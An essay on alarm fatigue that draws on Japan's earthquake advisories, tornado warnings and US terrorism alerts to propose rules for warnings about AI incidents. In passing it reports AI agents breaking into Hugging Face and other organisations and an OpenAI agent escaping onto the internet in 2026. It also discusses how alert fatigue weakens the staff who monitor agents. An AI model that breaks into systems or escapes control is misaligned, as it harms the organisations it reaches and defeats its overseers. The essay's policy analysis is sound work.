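If a megaquake follows 1% of warnings, the chance that n warnings in a row pass without one is 0.99^n, which falls to one half when n is 69. Even at two warnings a year, it would take Japan more than 34 years to reach an even chance that a megaquake had followed at least one of them. If a megaquake follows 0.4% of warnings, as for the Nankai advisory, reaching an even chance would take 173 warnings.

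The chance that none of Japan's three advisories would be followed by the event it warned of was 97.6% (0.996 × 0.99 × 0.99), so their record is almost exactly what the forecasters expected.

But someone who misunderstands the warnings will draw a different conclusion from the same record:

| Warnings so far | Chance that none is followed by the event, if each means 1% | If each means 10% | If each means 50% |
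|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.07% | Practically zero |

Some alarm fatigue may be a sensible reaction to a misunderstood probability. In *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information in terms of Earthquake Preparedness*, Ohtani and Hayashi report that in July 2023, a year before the first Nankai advisory, more than 60% of the people they surveyed in Japan thought an advisory would mean at least a 50% chance of a large earthquake within a week. Someone who believes this has good reason to distrust the forecasters after three advisories are each followed by a week without a large earthquake, and overwhelming reason after ten.

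When Ohtani and Hayashi asked again just after the first advisory ended, the share had fallen to about 30%. They warn that hindsight may explain part of the drop, because by then people knew that nothing had happened.

### How people responded in August 2024

Most people heard about the Nankai advisory, but few did much about it. Sekiya's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応* describes a University of Tokyo online survey of 9,400 people, 200 from each of Japan's 47 prefectures, which ran from 9 to 11 August while the advisory was in force. About 83% of people in the area at risk had heard of it, and 80% elsewhere. Among those who had heard of it, 20% in the area at risk and 26% elsewhere took no action.

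Even these figures overstate the response, because they count watching television news about the advisory as an action. In the area at risk, only 21% of those who had heard of the advisory checked their food and water, 10% checked how they would contact their family, and 9% checked that their furniture was secure. The sample was also two-thirds male and included few people under 40.

Sekiya blames the message. Officials asked for caution gently because they feared a panic, and he concludes that they should have been firmer. He told Jiji Press (*8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報*, 2024) that the assurance that daily life could continue may have registered more strongly with people than the call for caution.

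Local governments were unsure too. The Cabinet Office (2024) surveyed municipalities in the area at risk for *南海トラフ地震臨時情報を受けての防災対応に関するアンケート結果*, and 571 replied. Of these, 371 (65%) knew something about the system but were sometimes unsure how to respond, and only 123 (22%) knew it well and acted promptly. The Japan Times reports that another 12.8% had not known the details or what to do. One city cancelled its next few events but went ahead with a fireworks display that it expected to draw the biggest crowd of the period.

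In written comments, hotels and travel companies told the Cabinet Office about cancellations, including by visitors from elsewhere in Asia who did not rebook. Others gained customers who had changed their destination. The comments give no total, but Yasumoto's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応、フォローアップ調査* gives a better idea of the scale, with provisional figures from a November 2024 survey of about 9,600 people. About 7% had planned a trip or a family visit for the week of the advisory. Of those who had such plans and had heard of the advisory, about a third changed or cancelled them, or roughly 2% of everyone surveyed.

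Trips to the sea were affected most. Few people had planned one, but about 70% of those people changed or cancelled it. Officials wanted normal life to continue, but some beaches closed. Only 22% of people in the area at risk who knew of the advisory clearly remembered hearing that swimming was fine. Officials have to say clearly in a warning which activities can continue, or people will decide for themselves.

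### Did people plan to do less the next time?

Ohtani and Hayashi's second survey, from 20 to 22 August, covered 3,200 people in eight prefectures. They excluded people who had not heard of the advisory, and left Tokyo out of the results because most of it lies outside the area at risk. About 25% had done nothing. Just over half either had not become more alarmed or had calmed down within about three days, while the advisory was still in effect.

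That loss of attention was partly reasonable, since the risk after a large earthquake is highest at the start. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20, 2026* (2026) advises about a week of caution but notes that earthquakes with stronger shaking often come within two or three days.

Both surveys also asked what people would do if a future advisory stated a probability, which ranged from 1% to 80% in the 2023 survey and from 0.1% to 80% in the 2024 survey. Fewer people in 2024 than in 2023 intended to buy food, sleep in a safer room or take any of the other listed precautions, except checking an emergency bag. This decline, which followed a single advisory, is the closest thing to evidence of alarm fatigue in Japan.

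Fatigue is not the only possible explanation, however. At low probabilities, the share who intended to do nothing also fell, by nearly ten percentage points, whereas fatigue would have raised it. The 2023 intentions were also unrealistic. Nearly 60% had expected to check an emergency bag if the chance was 80%, but only about a quarter did so in August 2024, when the real chance was far lower. Intentions may have fallen later partly because people had become more honest about how little they would do.

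Over the same year, the share of people who kept drinking water for a disaster rose from 53% to 65%, and the share who kept food rose from 42% to 52%. The advisory may have helped, but so may the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024. Few people took on harder jobs. In Yasumoto's survey, only 2.4% of people with unsecured furniture secured any of it after the advisory.

More people, however, may change their travel plans. About half of Yasumoto's respondents said they would change or cancel a trip during another Nankai advisory, compared with the third who had done so in 2024. If people act on these intentions, the next advisory will cost hotels more and lead to fewer precautions. Repeated warnings therefore carry the risk that people respond less, and also that they keep responding in ways that do little for their safety.

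### The second northern advisory

The two advisories for Hokkaido and Sanriku came less than five months apart, so they are a better test of how people respond to repeated warnings. After the first, a Cabinet Office official said people had "generally accepted it calmly without much confusion", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025).

Rikuzentakata, a city on the coast of Iwate, surveyed its residents after each advisory. The local newspaper Tohkai Shimpo reported the second survey in *認知度は58％まで向上* (2026). The city sent that survey to 1,000 adults in June 2026, and about 47% replied. Of these, 57.5% had known of the system before the advisory, up 18.5 percentage points from the first survey, and 92% said they understood at least roughly what an advisory meant.

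About 31% of respondents took no action during the April advisory. The most common precautions were checking supplies (34%), checking evacuation routes (30%) and agreeing how to contact family (28%). The city also opened a shelter for anyone who preferred not to stay at home, and six people used it on the first night. The newspaper compares awareness in the two surveys but not action, so the results do not show whether people did less the second time. The 31% is also not comparable with the 20% from the Nankai survey, because that survey counted following the news as an action.

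After two advisories that were not followed by the event they warned of, 90% of respondents wanted the system to continue. That figure may be higher because people who reply to a survey about disasters probably care more about them than people who don't reply, and because the June earthquake off Iwate struck while the city was still collecting replies.

Support also depends on how researchers ask about it. In Sekiya's survey, people could choose any number of statements, and 40% to 45% chose one saying they wanted such information even if nothing followed. When Ohtani and Hayashi asked people to choose one option for the future, 74% wanted the advisories to continue, either unchanged or with better explanation beforehand, and only 5% wanted them to stop.

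Yoshio Nakamura, the head of Rikuzentakata's disaster office, expects residents to get used to the advisories. He is watching whether they get into the habit of checking their preparations or of doing nothing, but two advisories are too few to tell.

### What research on false alarms has found

Tornado warnings in the United States provide much more data, because the National Weather Service issues thousands a year and about three-quarters are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. After controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the time of day, they found that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people on average where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

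*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, reached a different conclusion. The actual share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether they reported taking shelter, and it was unrelated to the share they believed to be false. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings. Those who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to report taking shelter.

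In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did not and the roads froze. A computer advised them, and some groups received more false alarms than others. More false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

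The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted actual deaths but could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may have deadlier tornadoes for other reasons, such as weaker buildings or storms that are harder to see coming. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but people may misremember what they did or exaggerate how careful they are. Participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment saw the result of every forecast within moments, so they could learn how often the advice was wrong, whereas county residents rarely keep track.

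In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people's beliefs about false alarms did not match the local record. But people in counties with more false alarms reported taking less protective action, which makes the effect hard to dismiss. Lim and colleagues found no such link, so the disagreement is not only between surveys and death counts but also among surveys.

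None of this research covers warnings of a risk as low as 1%. A tornado follows about one tornado warning in four, and participants in the salt experiment faced frost often. Someone who receives 1% warnings may never see one come true, so fatigue could be worse. It could also be milder if people understand from the start that probably nothing will happen.

People who deal with alarms all day are at greater risk of fatigue than the public. *Alarm Fatigue* (Sendelbach and Funk, 2013) reports that 72% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false, and that nurses become desensitised to them. Staff who watch AI agents are more like these nurses than like people in a tornado zone. This is an argument for rules like OpenAI's 30-minute limit, which makes a pause the default after a severe alert. The pause then happens unless a tired responder actively dismisses the alert.

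### America's terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a five-colour scale of terrorism risk: green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The national level started at yellow and never went lower. The government raised it to orange five times by the end of 2003, and used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. The level for air travel then stayed at orange until the scale ended in 2011.

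People learn nothing about this week's risk from an "elevated" level that lasts nine years. The system's alerts had no end dates, so officials had to choose to lower the level, and anyone who did would have been blamed for an attack the next day. The public announcements often gave little detail about the threat and asked people only to be vigilant. A government task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst had a worrying lack of confidence in it.

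In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert. "Elevated" meant a credible threat, and "imminent" meant a credible, specific threat that was about to happen. Each alert had an end date, which the department could extend if it had new information. Where possible, an alert would also describe the threat and what people should do.

The department had little use for the new alerts and had issued none by December 2015. It therefore added a third, weaker form, the bulletin, which describes general trends in the threat. Bulletins have end dates too, but the department often replaced an expiring one with another much like it. Between January 2021 and November 2023 it issued eight, which covered the whole period except for a gap of about two weeks.

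End dates therefore helped only partly. Officials had to make a decision every few months, and after November 2023 the department let the series lapse for more than a year and a half. But the end dates did not prevent a long run of similar warnings. It is unclear whether people paid less attention to the later bulletins, so the American case is better evidence of how officials behave than of how the public responds.

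### How many warnings would 2026 have produced?

A regulator could easily issue too many AI warnings. If one had announced a week of raised risk each time an AI incident became public, starting with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, it would have issued eight warnings by 25 September. Some would have overlapped, but a warning would still have been in force on 41 of the 73 days from 21 July to 1 October. People would soon have treated raised risk as normal, as Americans did with the yellow level of the US terrorism alert system.

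Several of those warnings would also have had little to do with current risk, because the Google and Australian incidents were months old when they became public. It would be better to issue a warning only when the estimated risk for the coming week passes a published threshold. An old incident could still push the estimate past that threshold, but only if the flaw behind it was still open or it showed that other systems were in danger.

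Anyone can check whether Japan's trigger has been met, but even a simple rule needs explaining. News reports gave the June earthquake off Iwate a magnitude of 7.2, which seems to meet the threshold of 7. Within three hours, the Japan Meteorological Agency (2026) issued a notice explaining why there would be no advisory. The rule uses moment magnitude, which measures the size of the slip on the fault and takes longer to calculate. The earthquake's moment magnitude was only 6.8. A regulator that decides against an AI warning after a well-known incident should explain its decision just as quickly.

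### Rules for AI warnings

The table lists six rules for avoiding alarm fatigue. Applying any of them to AI is an inference, because nobody has studied how people respond to repeated warnings about AI incidents.

| Rule | Main support | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| State the probability, and that most warnings will come to nothing | LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, and the misread Nankai advisory | Evidence, though not from repeated 1% warnings |
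| Attach specific advice to each level | Confusion among Japanese municipalities | Evidence of the problem, judgement about the remedy |
| Give every warning an end date | The American colour scale | Experience with one country's system |
| Use few levels | The American scale, and Japan's two Nankai levels | Mostly judgement |
| Send warnings to people who can act on them | Tornado research, indirectly | Judgement |
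| Account publicly for every warning | Japanese practice | Judgement |

A regulator needs only as many warning levels as it has different sets of advice. The American government had five colours but never used the lowest two. Japan has only two levels for the Nankai Trough, and municipalities still asked the Cabinet Office to make the difference between them clearer. Sekiya points out that the Japanese word for the lower level sounds minor in a weather advisory but serious in the legal phrase "duty of care". Companies that took it in the legal sense chose the more cautious response.

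Two warning levels would probably be enough for AI. For example, the lower level might begin at a weekly risk of 1%, and recipients would replace any passwords they had shared with the developer's agents and check their logs. The higher level might begin at 5%, and recipients would disconnect the agents. These thresholds are invented, and the cost-loss rule can supply better ones. If a regulator cannot name anything people should do differently at some level, it can publish the estimate without calling it a warning.

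The advice should favour tasks that people can finish in a day. More than half of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents felt no sense of danger after three days, so most people asked to stay alert all week will stop before it ends. Replacing a password on the first day protects an organisation for the rest of the week, even if its staff forget the warning.

An end date does not seem to make people careless. In Yasumoto's survey, fewer than 4% of those who knew that the Nankai advisory had ended concluded that they no longer needed to prepare for an earthquake. Between 25% and 30% worried about whether it was really safe to relax, which is another reason to state the remaining risk in a closing notice. For the Nankai Trough, Sekiya puts the ordinary risk at about 1 in 1,000 a week, which adds up to almost 80% over 30 years if it stays constant.

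Sending warnings only to those who can act on them reduces the number that each person receives. If 20 laboratories each issued two warnings a year, everyone on a national list would receive 40, but a company that used agents from two of the laboratories would receive only four if warnings were targeted. If each warning had a 1% chance of being followed by an incident within the year, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of the 40 was, and few, if any, of the others would be.

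But a list of customers would have missed most of the victims in 2026. Agents broke into Hugging Face and the other organisations for reasons unrelated to whether those organisations used the developer's products. The regulator should therefore also keep a public page of current warnings, and contact organisations directly if it has reason to think that agents may reach their systems.

Public accounts of warnings that come to nothing have to distinguish sound forecasts from errors. A forecaster who gives a 1% warning has probably made no mistake if the event doesn't happen. Japan's earthquake early warning system, which detects earthquakes that have already begun, did make an error on 16 October 2026, when it warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan of strong shaking. Akinai (2026), in *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪*, reports that the system had estimated the magnitude of a 6.9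 earthquake near Kamchatka as 9.9. The strongest shaking in Japan was at the lowest level that people can feel. A safeguard that the Japan Meteorological Agency had added in 2020 to exclude distant instruments had not worked.

The agency published three statements that day, made an emergency fix in the evening and apologised. Nobody knows yet whether this preserved people's trust, but the agency could name a definite error and say what it had done about it. An apology after an ordinary 1% warning would be a mistake, because it would imply that the forecaster should have known that nothing would happen. A closing notice could instead read:

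> No break-in occurred this week. We had put the chance of one at about 1%, so we have learned very little about whether the repair has worked.

The regulator should publish its whole record once a year, including incidents that came without a warning, so that people can judge the warnings more fairly than they could from memory of the last few. If it issued 40 warnings a year, each giving a 1% chance of an incident, it would expect 0.4 incidents a year, and a year without any would be unremarkable. After five years and 200 warnings, it would expect two incidents, with a 13% chance of none.

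The regulator should also be careful about claiming that its warnings were correct. An OpenAI agent escaped onto the internet on 20 September 2026, two days after Google's disclosure. If the regulator had responded to that disclosure with a week-long warning, the escape would have made the warning look correct. But the break-ins Google disclosed had no apparent connection with the escape, so the regulator would have been right by coincidence.
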